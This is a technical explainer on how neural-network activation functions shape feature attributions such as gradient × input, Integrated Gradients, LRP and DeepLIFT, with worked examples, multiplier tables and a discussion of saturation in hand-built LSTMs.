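# How activation functions affect feature attributions in neural networks

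## Activation functions, attributions and what makes an attribution reliable

A feature attribution assigns each input of a neural network a score that estimates how much that input contributed to a particular output. For an image classifier, the inputs are pixels and the scores form a heatmap over the image. For a language model, the inputs are usually words or pieces of words. Researchers use attributions to find out what a trained model relies on, for instance whether a network that classifies chest X-rays responds to the lung or to a marker in the corner of the film.

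Most attribution methods compute their scores by passing a signal backward through the network, from the output to the input. The signal goes through every activation function, the simple nonlinear function that each unit applies to its input. The choice of activation function therefore affects both what the network learns in training and the signal from which the scores are computed. The effect on the signal can be calculated directly, but the effect on learning is much harder to predict, and a comparison between two networks normally mixes the two.

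### Layers and activation functions

A network consists of layers of units. Unit j takes the numbers xᵢ that arrive from the layer below, multiplies each by a learned weight wⱼᵢ, and adds a learned constant bⱼ, the bias. The result is the unit's pre-activation zⱼ. The unit then applies a fixed nonlinear function f and hands the result to the next layer:

zⱼ = Σᵢ wⱼᵢxᵢ + bⱼ,  output = f(zⱼ)

Without f, the whole stack would reduce to a single weighted sum and could not represent a complicated function, however many layers it had, as Ye (2026) points out in *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning*. The slope f′(z) is the rate at which the unit's output changes with its pre-activation z. Most of what follows concerns seven activation functions.

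| Function | f(z) | Range | Slope f′(z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU (rectified linear unit) | max(0, z) | 0 and above | 0 for z < 0, 1 for z > 0 |
| Leaky ReLU | z for z > 0, otherwise az, with a small a such as 0.01 | all real numbers | a for z < 0, 1 for z > 0 |
| Sigmoid, σ | 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) | between 0 and 1 | σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), at most 0.25 |
| Tanh | (eᶻ − e⁻ᶻ) / (eᶻ + e⁻ᶻ) | between −1 and 1 | 1 − tanh²(z), at most 1 |
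| Softplus with sharpness β | (1/β) ln(1 + e^(βz)) | above 0 | σ(βz), between 0 and 1 |
| GELU (Gaussian error linear unit) | zΦ(z) | about −0.17 and above | Φ(z) + zφ(z), from about −0.13 to 1.13 |
| SiLU (sigmoid linear unit) | zσ(z) | about −0.28 and above | σ(z) + zσ(z)(1 − σ(z)), from about −0.10 to 1.10 |

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and φ is its density. ReLU and leaky ReLU have a kink at zero, where the slope jumps and is undefined. Softplus smooths out ReLU's kink. The gap between the two curves is largest at z = 0, where it equals ln 2/β, so softplus approaches ReLU as β grows. Sigmoid and tanh flatten out on both sides, so a unit whose input is far from zero barely responds to changes in that input, which is called saturation. GELU and SiLU look like smooth versions of ReLU, but both dip below zero for moderately negative z,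 and their slope is negative to the left of the minimum.

ReLU is still the usual choice in ordinary multilayer networks. *CoLLM* (2026), a toolbox for analysing particle collisions, uses it by default for hidden layers and offers leaky ReLU for cases where units stuck at zero hurt performance.

Language models now use the transformer architecture, which alternates between attention layers, where information moves between words, and feed-forward layers, which process each word's representation separately. The original transformer used ReLU in its feed-forward layers, and BERT, GPT-2 and GPT-3 used GELU, according to *Ghost in the Kernel* (2026). Gated layers have since largely replaced both. A gated layer computes two weighted sums, u and v, from the same input, applies an activation function to one of them, and multiplies the result by the other. In SwiGLU, the most common version, the output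 is u · SiLU(v). *Prox* (2026) lists Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral among the models that use SwiGLU. *DECO* (2026) notes that SwiGLU is also the norm in mixture-of-experts models, which contain many parallel feed-forward blocks, or experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each word.

Two exceptions are Google's Gemma 3 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano. Gemma 3 gates with a tanh approximation of GELU, and *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) gives the formula. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) uses squared ReLU, max(0, z)², in its experts. In *Training nGPT* (2026), SwiGLU reached a training loss up to about 1% lower than squared ReLU but ran up to 5% slower. Developers choose activation functions for reasons such as training loss and speed, and ease of explanation does not seem to be a factor.

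Sigmoid is now used mainly as a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that scales another signal. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), Qwen3.5 applies sigmoid gates to the output of its full-attention layers, and the model in *Motif 3* (2026) does the same. Sigmoid also suits a final output that has to be a probability. According to Ye, tanh is used mostly for gating in recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one step at a time.

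One model can contain several of these functions, so asking how "the" activation function affects its attributions is a simplification. The Chinese open-weight model described in the technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) uses SwiGLU in the feed-forward layers, the square root of softplus in the router, sigmoids on the mappings that carry information into and out of each layer, and ReLU in the component that selects which earlier parts of a long text to attend to.

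### Seven attribution methods

Fix one output of the network, S(x), for example the score for the class "dog" on an image x. The simplest attribution is the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as feature i changes:

∂S/∂xᵢ

A saliency map displays its absolute value. Gradient maps tend to look speckled, and SmoothGrad, which Smilkov and colleagues proposed in 2017, tries to clean them up by averaging the gradient over n copies of the input with random Gaussian noise εₖ added:

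(1/n) Σₖ ∂S/∂xᵢ evaluated at x + εₖ

Gradient × input multiplies the gradient by the feature's own value. Its inventors wanted sharper maps, though the product also turns a rate of change into an estimated amount:

xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ

Integrated Gradients measures a feature's contribution against a baseline x̄, a reference input that is often all zeros. It averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input:

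(xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂S/∂xᵢ evaluated at x̄ + α(x − x̄) dα

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output value S(x) and divides it among the units of the layer below, then divides each share again, until it reaches the input. Under its most common rule, the ε-rule, unit i receives from each unit j above it a share in proportion to what i fed into j:

rᵢ = Σⱼ rⱼ · wⱼᵢxᵢ / (zⱼ + ε · sign(zⱼ))

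The small constant ε keeps the denominator away from zero, and in hidden layers xᵢ stands for the output of unit i. DeepLIFT, in its Rescale version, works the same way but divides up the difference from a baseline, S(x) − S(x̄). It runs the baseline through the network first and records every unit's pre-activation z̄ⱼ:

rᵢ = Σⱼ rⱼ · wⱼᵢ(xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) / (zⱼ − z̄ⱼ)

Occlusion needs no backward signal at all. It replaces a feature with a neutral value, usually zero, and records how far the output falls:

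S(x) − S(x with xᵢ = 0)

*Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) proved that LRP and DeepLIFT can both be computed like ordinary gradients, with the slope f′(z) at each unit replaced by another factor, the backward multiplier g(z). This is why the activation function affects them too. Occlusion avoids this particular dependence, but it needs a fresh run of the network for every feature, which can take hours for a single image. On images, its result also changes with the size of the blanked-out patch.

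### Sensitivity and contribution

These methods measure two different things, sensitivity and contribution. Sensitivity is how the output would respond to a tiny change in a feature. Contribution is how much of the current output is due to the feature's current value, compared with some baseline.

Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference between sensitivity and contribution with a linear model of an investor's capital after ten years, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the sums put into two investments. The gradient is 1.05 for the first investment and 10 for the second, so the next dollar should go into the second. But if the investor had put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the final capital would be $115,000, with $105,000 coming from the first and $10,000 from the second. The second investment ranks first by sensitivity and last by contribution, and both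 rankings are correct.

The gradient and SmoothGrad measure sensitivity. The other five methods are meant to measure contribution, and in this linear model, with a zero baseline, they all give exactly 105,000 dollars for the first investment and 10,000 for the second. But contribution always depends on the baseline. If the baseline is instead someone who put 99,000 dollars into the first investment and nothing into the second, the same investor's first investment contributes only 1,050 dollars, while the second still contributes 10,000. This reverses the ranking again, although the model and the input are unchanged.

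A single ReLU is enough to make the five methods disagree. For example, S = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) outputs 1 at the input (1, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0). Gradient × input gives each feature a score of 1, because the slope at the input is 1, and LRP gives the same scores. Integrated Gradients gives each feature ½, because the unit is off for the first half of the path from the baseline. DeepLIFT also gives each ½. Occlusion gives each feature 1, because removing either one reduces the output to 0.

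### What reliability means

"Reliable" can mean at least three things here, and a method can have any one of them without the others.

Faithfulness is how closely the attribution scores match what the model uses, and it is what most people want from an explanation. Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2026) call it fidelity in *A Human-Centered Validation of the Explainability-Performance Coefficient*.

Completeness means that the scores add up to S(x) − S(x̄). In the ReLU example, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT satisfy it because their scores sum to ½ + ½ = 1, while the scores from gradient × input, LRP and occlusion sum to 2, which is too high. Completeness rules out some mistakes but guarantees little. For example, a method would still be complete if it assigned the entire difference to the top-left pixel of every image, although its attributions would be useless.

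Stability means that two nearly identical inputs receive nearly identical attributions. (Oliva and Lago-Fernández reserve "robustness" for resilience to adversarial manipulation and to changes in the model.) Stability is also easy to achieve on its own, since a method that returned the same map for every input would be perfectly stable. More stability is not always better, because if the model relies on different evidence for two similar images, faithful attributions for those images must also differ.

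### Deletion tests

Completeness and stability can be computed directly. Faithfulness is harder to measure because nobody knows which features the model really uses. The usual substitute is a deletion test. The tester ranks the features by their scores, replaces the highest-ranked ones with a neutral value, runs the network again, and repeats with more features replaced. If the ranking is faithful, the output should fall quickly. Removing the lowest-ranked features first should change it little. Oliva and Lago-Fernández combine both removal orders in one score. They split the features at some percentage k, compare the model's performance after removing the bottom k percent with its performance after removing all the rest, and divide the difference by the original performance. They also multiply by k/100, which gives more weight to explanations that preserve performance with few features.

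The reliability of this test depends on how pixels are removed. An image with scattered black pixels is unlike the training images, so the network's output may fall because the image is unusual rather than because the removed pixels contained evidence. Oliva and Lago-Fernández report that filling the gaps from a blurred copy of the image reduces this problem on complex photographs, though the choice of filling still matters.

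The number of features removed also affects which attribution method does better. Ancona and colleagues compared Integrated Gradients and occlusion on a network with sigmoid units that classified a handwritten zero. Integrated Gradients gave high scores to the empty space in the middle of the digit, and occlusion did not. A person would probably prefer the Integrated Gradients map, because a hole in the middle is a good sign of a zero. When the researchers deleted pixels one at a time in the order each method ranked them, the output changed faster with occlusion's ranking for about the first 20 pixels, and faster with Integrated Gradients' after that. Occlusion tests each pixel alone, so it gives low scores to white pixels when many of them provide the same evidence.

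The same conflict arises in the ReLU example above. Each feature's score must be 1 to predict the effect of removing that feature alone, but the two scores must total 1 to be complete. Ancona and colleagues considered a more general requirement, that the scores of any n features add up to the change in output when all n are removed. They proved that none of the methods they studied (all of those above except the plain gradient and SmoothGrad) can meet it for every n unless the model behaves linearly. With only one score per feature, these methods cannot represent interactions between features.

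### The trouble with retraining

Suppose someone trains one network with ReLU and another with tanh on the same images, computes attributions for both, and finds that the tanh maps look cleaner. This doesn't show that tanh makes attributions better, because the two networks have different weights and may have learned to use different pixels. If they did, the maps should differ, and each may be accurate for its own network.

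For example, suppose two features always have the same value in the training data. A network that puts all its weight on the first feature has the same accuracy as one that puts all its weight on the second, but a perfect attribution method will return opposite maps for the two networks.

Ancona and colleagues trained four convolutional networks (the standard design for images) on handwritten digits, one each with ReLU, tanh, sigmoid and softplus. They say that a model's errors are hard to tell from errors of the method that explains it. Training several networks per activation function, from different random starting points, would at least show how much the attribution maps vary when the activation function stays the same. A cleaner design keeps the weights fixed and changes only the backward multiplier, which leaves the model unchanged, so any difference in the maps comes from the method.

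Deletion tests help because they check each attribution map against the network that produced it, but they do not make maps from different networks fully comparable. A tanh network and a ReLU network may react differently to a blanked-out patch even when their maps are equally faithful, and the network whose predictions degrade sooner will seem to have the better explanation.

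## The factor each activation applies to the backward signal

LRP and DeepLIFT can be computed like gradients with a different backward multiplier g(z), so one formula covers them, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients. This formula can be used to work out how ReLU, tanh or SiLU will affect the scores before looking at any heatmaps.

### The modified chain rule

Suppose a feature x feeds two hidden units with weights 2 and −1, and the output S adds up the two units' outputs with weights 3 and 1. There are two paths from x to S. A small change in x is multiplied along the first path by 2, by the slope of the first unit's activation function, and by 3. Along the second path the factors are −1, the second unit's slope, and 1. The gradient is the sum of the two products:

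∂S/∂x = 6f′(z₁) − f′(z₂)

With ReLU and the same weights, the gradient is 5 when both units are active and −1 when only the second is active.

Larger networks have more and longer paths, but the rule is the same. Ancona and colleagues write it with g(z) in place of the slope:

∂ᵍS/∂xᵢ = Σ over paths from i to S of (product of the weights) · (product of the g(z))

The activation function helps determine the pre-activations z in the forward pass, but it enters the backward pass only through g. The formula covers fully connected, convolutional, recurrent and pooling layers, as long as the network never multiplies two signals together.

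Nobody has to list the paths. The computer starts with a backward signal of 1 at the output and works down one layer at a time. The signal δᵢ that reaches unit i comes from all the units j that i feeds:

δᵢ = Σⱼ wⱼᵢ g(zⱼ) δⱼ

This is ordinary backpropagation with g in place of f′. The four methods use it as follows, where z̄ is the unit's pre-activation at the baseline:

| Method | Score of feature i | Multiplier g(z) |
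|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | xᵢδᵢ | f′(z) |
| LRP (ε-rule) | xᵢδᵢ | f(z)/z |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ)δᵢ | (f(z) − f(z̄))/(z − z̄) |
| Integrated Gradients | (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) · average of δᵢ from baseline to input | f′(z), recomputed at every point |

The first and last rows follow from the definitions. The other two need a proof.

### Why LRP and DeepLIFT are modified gradients

If g(z) = f(z)/z and the constant ε is small enough to ignore, every unit's relevance in LRP equals its output times the backward signal, rᵢ = xᵢδᵢ. The proof is by induction from the top layer down.

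At the output the claim is true by definition, because LRP starts with a relevance of S(x) and the backward signal starts at 1. Now suppose that it holds for every unit j in some layer, so that rⱼ = f(zⱼ)δⱼ. The ε-rule then gives a unit i in the layer below

rᵢ = Σⱼ rⱼ · wⱼᵢxᵢ/zⱼ = xᵢ · Σⱼ wⱼᵢ · (f(zⱼ)/zⱼ) · δⱼ = xᵢδᵢ

The last step is the recursion for δᵢ with the new multiplier, so the claim also holds one layer closer to the input. Repeating the argument layer by layer shows that it holds at the input.

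Papers on LRP often describe the same rule differently. Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, note that most versions pass relevance through an activation function unchanged, even when the function is GELU. Relevance is a value times a signal, so if the value changes from f(z) to z on the way back through the unit, the signal must be multiplied by f(z)/z to keep relevance unchanged.

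For DeepLIFT, the induction uses differences from the baseline. If rⱼ = (f(zⱼ) − f(z̄ⱼ))δⱼ, then dividing by zⱼ − z̄ⱼ, as the Rescale rule requires, gives the difference quotient as the multiplier. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) had already defined a "chain rule for multipliers" for DeepLIFT in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*. It has the same form as the chain rule for gradients, so Ancona and colleagues only had to check that the individual factors match.

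The two proofs also show how the methods treat biases differently. In DeepLIFT, the bias cancels in the difference zⱼ − z̄ⱼ, so the shares passed back from unit j add up to the full amount it received. In LRP, zⱼ includes the bias, so LRP assigns a fraction bⱼ/zⱼ of the relevance to the bias. For ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) at (1, 1), that share was −1, which is why the LRP scores of the inputs added up to 2 when the output was 1.

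Deep learning software computes gradients automatically, so one can implement LRP or DeepLIFT by overriding only the derivative of the activation function, which took Ancona and colleagues a few lines of code. In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) similarly rewrite f(z) as z · [f(z)/z] and tell the software to treat the bracket as a constant. This leaves the network's output unchanged but turns the slope into f(z)/z. This way, they computed AttnLRP, a version of LRP for transformers, 1.8 to 2 times as fast on BERT as with a toolbox that computes every layer's relevance explicitly, and about 1.5 to 1.6 times as fast on a small Llama model.

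### The multipliers in numbers

The table gives the multipliers for a pre-activation close to zero (z = 0.1) and one far from zero (z = 4), with a baseline of z̄ = 0. Gradient × input uses the multiplier labelled "slope", LRP uses "ratio" and DeepLIFT uses "quotient".

| Function | Slope at 0.1 | Ratio at 0.1 | Quotient at 0.1 | Slope at 4 | Ratio at 4 | Quotient at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
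| ReLU | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tanh | 0.990 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.0013 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Sigmoid | 0.249 | 5.250 | 0.250 | 0.018 | 0.246 | 0.121 |
| Softplus (β = 1) | 0.525 | 7.444 | 0.513 | 0.982 | 1.005 | 0.831 |
| SiLU | 0.550 | 0.525 | 0.525 | 1.053 | 0.982 | 0.982 |

The slope and the quotient nearly agree at z = 0.1 because the quotient is the average slope between z̄ and z, and the slope hardly changes over such a short distance. At z = 4, the average still includes the steep part of the curve near zero, so for tanh the quotient is about 190 times the slope.

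Sigmoid and softplus do not pass through the origin, so with z̄ = 0 their ratio equals the quotient plus a nonzero term, f(0)/z. For sigmoid this term is 0.5/z, which is 5 at z = 0.1 and keeps growing as z approaches zero until ε caps it. The quotient always stays within the range of the activation's slope, so for sigmoid it stays below 0.25.

For SiLU, the methods can disagree even about the sign of the factor. At z = −2 the slope is −0.09, while the ratio and the quotient are both 0.12. A path through such a unit therefore receives opposite signs under gradient × input and LRP, and the signs of the weights determine which method gives the positive one.

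### When the methods coincide

If every activation function is ReLU, LRP and gradient × input give identical scores, because the slope and the ratio are both 1 for positive z and both 0 for negative z. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues proved this in *Not Just A Black Box* (2016), before Ancona and colleagues did, but they stated it for all piecewise-linear activation functions, which is too broad. "Hard tanh", which equals z between −1 and 1 and is constant outside that range, is piecewise linear, but at z = 4 its slope is 0 and its ratio is 0.25. For the slope and the ratio to agree everywhere, f(z) must equal z · f′(z), so f must be a straight line through the origin on each side of zero. Of the seven functions in this report, only ReLU and leaky ReLU satisfy this.

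LRP coincides with DeepLIFT when the baseline is zero, the network has no biases, and f(0) = 0. A zero input then produces zero at every unit, so z̄ and f(z̄) are both zero and DeepLIFT's multiplier reduces to f(z)/z. ReLU, tanh, GELU and SiLU satisfy f(0) = 0, but sigmoid and softplus do not. A bias can also make the methods disagree. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje consider a single ReLU with a bias of −10. At x = 10.01 the output is 0.01, and DeepLIFT assigns 0.01 to x, while LRP and gradient × input assign 10.01 to x and −10 to the bias.

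*Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2021) proved that Integrated Gradients gives the same scores as the other three methods when the network has only ReLUs and no biases. These scores are also complete. Multiplying the input by a positive number α multiplies every pre-activation by α, so no unit switches on or off between the zero baseline and the input. The gradient is therefore the same all along the line, and its average equals the gradient at the input. Integrated Gradients then needs only one gradient calculation instead of the usual 20 to 300. Hesse and colleagues report that removing the biases reduced accuracy surprisingly little in the two application areas they tried.

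Their proof covers a wider class of networks, those in which scaling the input by α scales the output by αᵏ for some k of at least 1. For these networks, Integrated Gradients equals gradient × input divided by k. A single bias-free layer of squared ReLUs has k = 2, so each feature's Integrated Gradients score is half its gradient × input score.

### Why DeepLIFT only approximates Integrated Gradients

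In a network with a single layer of activation functions, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients agree exactly, with or without biases. As the input moves in a straight line from the baseline, each pre-activation moves in a straight line from z̄ to z, and the average slope along the way is

∫₀¹ f′(z̄ + α(z − z̄)) dα = (f(z) − f(z̄))/(z − z̄)

which is DeepLIFT's multiplier. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* describes DeepLIFT as "a layerwise Integrated Gradients" for this reason (the 2021 paper proves the equivalence for one layer at a time).

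With two or more layers the agreement breaks down. Integrated Gradients multiplies the slopes along a path at each point and then averages the products, while DeepLIFT averages at each unit and then multiplies the averages. An example from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, the paper that introduced Integrated Gradients, makes the difference concrete. It uses two small networks:

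A: ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

B: ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

They compute the same function. When x₁ is below 1 both output 0, and otherwise the two formulas are identical. At the input (3, 1) the output is 1, and at the baseline (0, 0) it is 0. The scores for x₁ and x₂ are:

| Method | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 3, −1 | 3, −1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 |
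| DeepLIFT | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 |

In network B, the path from x₁ crosses two ReLUs. Along the line from the baseline to the input, the lower ReLU is active for the last two thirds and the upper one for the last half. Both are therefore active for half of the line, and Integrated Gradients gives x₁ a score of 3 · ½ = 1.5. DeepLIFT uses only the values at the two ends. It gives the lower unit the correct multiplier, ⅔. The upper unit's pre-activation falls from 0 to −⅓ before rising to 1, but because its pre-activation and output both start at 0 and end at 1, DeepLIFT assigns it a multiplier of 1, as if it had been active throughout. DeepLIFT's score for x₁ is therefore 3 · ⅔ · 1 = 2.

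Using the true average slope at each unit wouldn't solve the problem. The product, ⅔ · ½ = ⅓, would be too low because the upper unit is active only at points where the lower one is too.

Sundararajan and colleagues consider this a serious defect. Training could produce either network, and they argue that an explanation shouldn't depend on which one it produces. They say LRP also fails this test, but whether it does depends on the version. LRP gives the same scores as DeepLIFT here if its denominators leave out the biases. With the ε-rule as defined above, it equals gradient × input and gives both networks the same scores.

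The defect may matter less in practice, because Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT's scores were usually close to those of Integrated Gradients in their experiments. DeepLIFT's scores are also still complete in both networks, since 2 − 1 and 1.5 − 0.5 both equal 1.

### Multiplied signals

DeepLIFT can lose even completeness when a network multiplies two signals. Ancona and colleagues give the example

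h = ReLU(x₁ − 1) · ReLU(x₂)

At the input (3, 1), the two factors are 2 and 1, so h = 2. At the baseline (0, 0), h = 0. The modified chain rule changes the derivative only at activation functions, so the multiplication keeps its ordinary derivative, and the derivative with respect to each factor is the value of the other. The score for x₁ is 3 · ⅔ · 1 = 2, and the score for x₂ is 1 · 1 · 2 = 2. The method credits the whole product to each factor, so the scores add up to 4, twice the change in the output.

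Integrated Gradients gives 4/3 and 2/3, which correctly sum to 2. Both factors grow along the path from the baseline, so the method doesn't credit either one as if the other were at its final value the whole way.

A separate rule for products, which Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues included in their 2016 version of DeepLIFT, fixes the problem. It sets each factor's multiplier to the other factor's baseline value plus half of that other factor's change. In the example, this halves both scores to 1 and restores completeness, though the scores still differ from those of Integrated Gradients. Every gated layer, including SwiGLU, contains such a product, so the problem is common.

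### Depth, shrinkage and reweighting

A path's contribution is a product, so small factors compound. The slope of a sigmoid is at most 0.25, so ten sigmoid layers multiply the signal on any path by at most 0.25¹⁰, or about one millionth. GELU's slope can reach about 1.13, so ten GELU layers could in principle enlarge the signal by a factor of 3.4.

The weights also multiply the signal, so large weights can offset small slopes. For example, a weight of 4 cancels a slope of 0.25. A sigmoid network with large weights therefore doesn't necessarily have a tiny gradient. Binder and colleagues state that in a network of n layers, the size of the gradient is at most Lⁿ⁻¹ times the product of the layers' weight norms. Here L is the steepest slope of the activation function, and a layer's weight norm is the most that its weights can stretch a signal.

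A tiny gradient also does less harm to an attribution than one might expect. If the activation functions multiply every path by the same positive number C, then C can be taken outside the sum over paths:

score of i = C · xᵢ · Σ over paths of (product of the weights)

Every score shrinks by the same factor, C, so the ranking of the features and the ratios between their scores stay the same. A heatmap that scales its colours to the largest score will look identical whether C is 1 or one millionth. However, the scores can no longer be read as amounts, because they don't add up to the change in the output. The scores still shrink equally if the factor differs between layers, as long as all units within a layer share the same factor and every path crosses every layer.

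In real networks, units in the same layer have different pre-activations, so their factors differ, and this changes the ranking of features. Suppose S = tanh(x₁) + tanh(x₂), with input (0.1, 4) and a zero baseline. The first feature contributes 0.100 to the output and the second contributes 0.999. DeepLIFT, LRP and Integrated Gradients assign exactly these scores. Gradient × input multiplies 0.1 by 0.990 and 4 by 0.0013, which gives 0.099 and 0.005, so the feature that contributes about nine tenths of the output gets a much lower score than the other. If both inputs were 4, both scores would shrink equally and the features would stay tied.

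ReLU multiplies the backward signal by 1 or 0, so it either passes the signal unchanged or blocks it. This makes it the most extreme of the functions, despite its reputation for preserving gradients. A path through ten ReLUs carries a signal only if all ten are active. If each were active half of the time, independently of the others, about one path in a thousand would carry a signal.

*Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry* (2017) shows that deep networks with S-shaped activation functions, unlike ReLU networks, can pass signals in all directions at nearly their original strength if their initial weights are chosen well. This result concerns training and doesn't show that S-shaped functions give better attributions, particularly since training can later push their units into the functions' flat regions.

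Applying the same factor at every unit still changes the ranking if some paths are longer than others. With a factor of 0.25 per unit, a path through two units is 64 times stronger than an equally weighted path through five. This happens in residual networks, where skip connections carry a signal past a block of layers unchanged, but not in plain networks, where all paths have the same length.

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, measured the effect in a 110-layer image classifier with 54 blocks. They sent the gradient back along single, randomly chosen paths and found that its size fell roughly exponentially with the number of blocks on the path. Over 95% of paths cross 19 to 35 blocks, but most of the gradient came from paths that cross roughly 5 to 17 blocks (10 to 34 layers). The blocks contained convolutions and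 normalisation as well as ReLU, so the activation function alone can't explain the decay. A gradient map adds up these same paths, so in a network like this it probably reflects the short paths much more than the long ones.

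## Saturation and features that lose their gradient

In the example S = tanh(x₁) + tanh(x₂), gradient × input gave almost no score to the feature that contributed nine tenths of the output, because that feature's unit lay on the flat tail of tanh. This is the simplest case of saturation. Saturation can also mean that the output of a whole network has gone flat. People often confuse both kinds of saturation with the vanishing gradients that slow down training.

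### Units, networks and training

A unit is saturated when its slope f′(z) is close to 0. For tanh, the slope is less than one millionth at z = 8.

A network is saturated at an input x when small changes to x barely move the output, so that every ∂S/∂xᵢ is close to 0. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2016) uses the word in this sense. One saturated unit doesn't saturate the network if small changes to x still move the output through other paths, as changes to x₁ do in the tanh example.

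Sundararajan and colleagues found that even accurate networks saturate. They suggest that important features have large gradients early in training and lose them once the network has learned to use them, because the input then lies far from the decision boundary. If so, a network can be saturated because it has learned well, and its accuracy doesn't show that its gradients are informative. By contrast, a network that starts training with vanishing gradients, which are tiny derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, learns slowly or not at all.

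### A saturated network of ReLUs

Replacing sigmoid and tanh with ReLU doesn't prevent saturation. In their 2017 paper, Sundararajan and colleagues give an example with one feature and one ReLU:

F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, x is responsible for the entire change in the output, but the gradient at x = 2 is 0. Gradient × input therefore gives x a score of 0. LRP with the ε-rule also gives x a score of 0, because the two methods produce the same scores in ReLU networks.

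Integrated Gradients gives the correct score of 1. The gradient is 1 on the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half, so it averages ½, and 2 · ½ = 1. DeepLIFT also gives 1. The ReLU's pre-activation falls from 1 to −1 while its output falls from 1 to 0, so its multiplier is ½.

Sundararajan and colleagues turned the example into a requirement called sensitivity. If the input and the baseline differ in a single feature and the outputs differ, that feature must get a nonzero score. Every complete method satisfies this, because the one feature has to account for the whole difference.

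Integrated Gradients can still return zero if the output is flat all the way from the baseline to the input. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) gives the example of ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2), which is flat wherever x₁ + x₂ is below 2 (a later section covers such inactive ReLUs). Zero is the right answer for that baseline because there is no change in output to divide among the features, although *HETA* counts it as a failure of Integrated Gradients. A zero attribution does not mean that the features can never affect the output.

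### Networks with a known explanation

With a trained network, it is hard to tell whether a blank attribution map is wrong. Hao (2020) avoided this problem by setting every weight by hand in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) is a recurrent network that carries a memory from one step to the next. Sigmoid gates control how much old memory it keeps, how much new information it adds and how much it outputs. The new information passes through a tanh.

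One of Hao's networks detects whether a string of letters contains "ab", "bc", "cd" or "dc", possibly with other letters in between. The string "accb" contains "ab" in this sense, so a correct attribution map highlights the a and the b. The network adds tanh(u) to a counter for each relevant letter, and Hao varied u to make the tanh more or less saturated.

Gradient × input gave a blank map at u = 8, although the network's output was almost the same as at u = 4 (0.762 versus 0.761). The counter increases by tanh(ux), where x is 1 when the letter is present. The derivative of this increase at x = 1 is u(1 − tanh²(u)), which is 0.42 at u = 1, 0.005 at u = 4 and 0.000004 at u = 8.

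Integrated Gradients still gave nonzero scores at u = 64, because its path starts at x = 0, where tanh is steep. However, its maps for u = 8, 16 and 64 looked different, even though the three networks classify every string identically and their counter steps for a whole letter differ by less than 0.001. The maps differ because the scores also depend on how the networks respond to fractions of letters, which never occur in real strings. At one twentieth of a letter, the counter step is tanh(0.4) = 0.38 for u = 8 and tanh(3.2) = 0.997 for u = 64.

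Integrated Gradients also failed on a more heavily saturated network, which predicts the next closing bracket in a string such as "[([]". Hao got all-zero maps from this method and from both simpler gradient methods. Exact Integrated Gradients scores must add up to the difference between the network's output and its baseline output, so where that difference was not zero, the numerical sum probably missed a very narrow jump in the output. Comparing the sum of the scores with the difference would reveal such an error.

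LRP did highlight the matching bracket in this network. Its multiplier for tanh, f(z)/z, shrinks only in proportion to 1/z, and the large weights that push z into the flat region offset this decrease.

LRP failed on another of Hao's networks, which classifies strings by whether they have more a's than b's. The network adds a fixed amount to its memory for each a and subtracts the same amount for each b, so its memory returns to zero after "aabb". LRP divides relevance in proportion to values, so a memory of zero gets no relevance, and neither do the four letters that produced it. These zero scores are wrong because each letter affected the count.

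The gates determine how close to zero the memory gets. Hao set them to σ(m), which approaches 1 as m grows, and tested LRP on 1,000 random strings that each contained an opening stretch with equal numbers of a's and b's:

| m | Average memory after equal a's and b's | Accuracy | Strings where LRP left that stretch blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.0087 | 90.1% | 0.2% |
| 6 | −0.0013 | 99.8% | 6.5% |
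| 8 | −0.00018 | 100% | 42.1% |
| 10 | −0.000025 | 100% | 92.3% |
| 12 | −0.0000033 | 100% | 99.8% |

At m = 4 the gates leak a little, which lowers accuracy but leaves a small remainder in the memory. In principle, any remainder is enough for LRP to restore the letters' scores to normal size, because LRP divides by it on the backward pass. The constant ε in the denominator, which Hao set to 0.001, probably prevents this when the remainder is much smaller than ε. Saturated gates therefore made the network more accurate but its LRP maps worse.

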